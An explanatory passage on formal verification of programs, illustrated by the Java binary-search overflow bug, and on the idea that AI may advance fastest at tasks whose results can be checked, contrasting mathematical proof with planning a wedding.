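Programming has the widest range of checks. Lean lists Velvet, a tool released in 2025 for proving that ordinary programs meet their specifications. But software often relies on manual review or partial testing (de Moura, 2025). A formal proof can cover all of a function's possible inputs at once. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years.

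In 2006 Joshua Bloch, a programmer at Google, reported that a search routine he had written for the Java language failed on very large lists. The bug had gone unnoticed for about nine years. A well-known textbook contained the same bug, along with an argument that its program was correct. The argument treated whole numbers as unlimited, but a computer's ordinary integers have a maximum. A formal proof would have revealed the bug only if it had defined integers as the computer does.

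AI may also improve fastest at work that can be checked reliably. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Parts of that job are easy to check, such as whether the hall seats 120 guests and whether the caterer arrives before the guests. But a planner who puts two quarrelling relatives at the same table may not discover the mistake until the wedding, when it is too late to try another seating plan.
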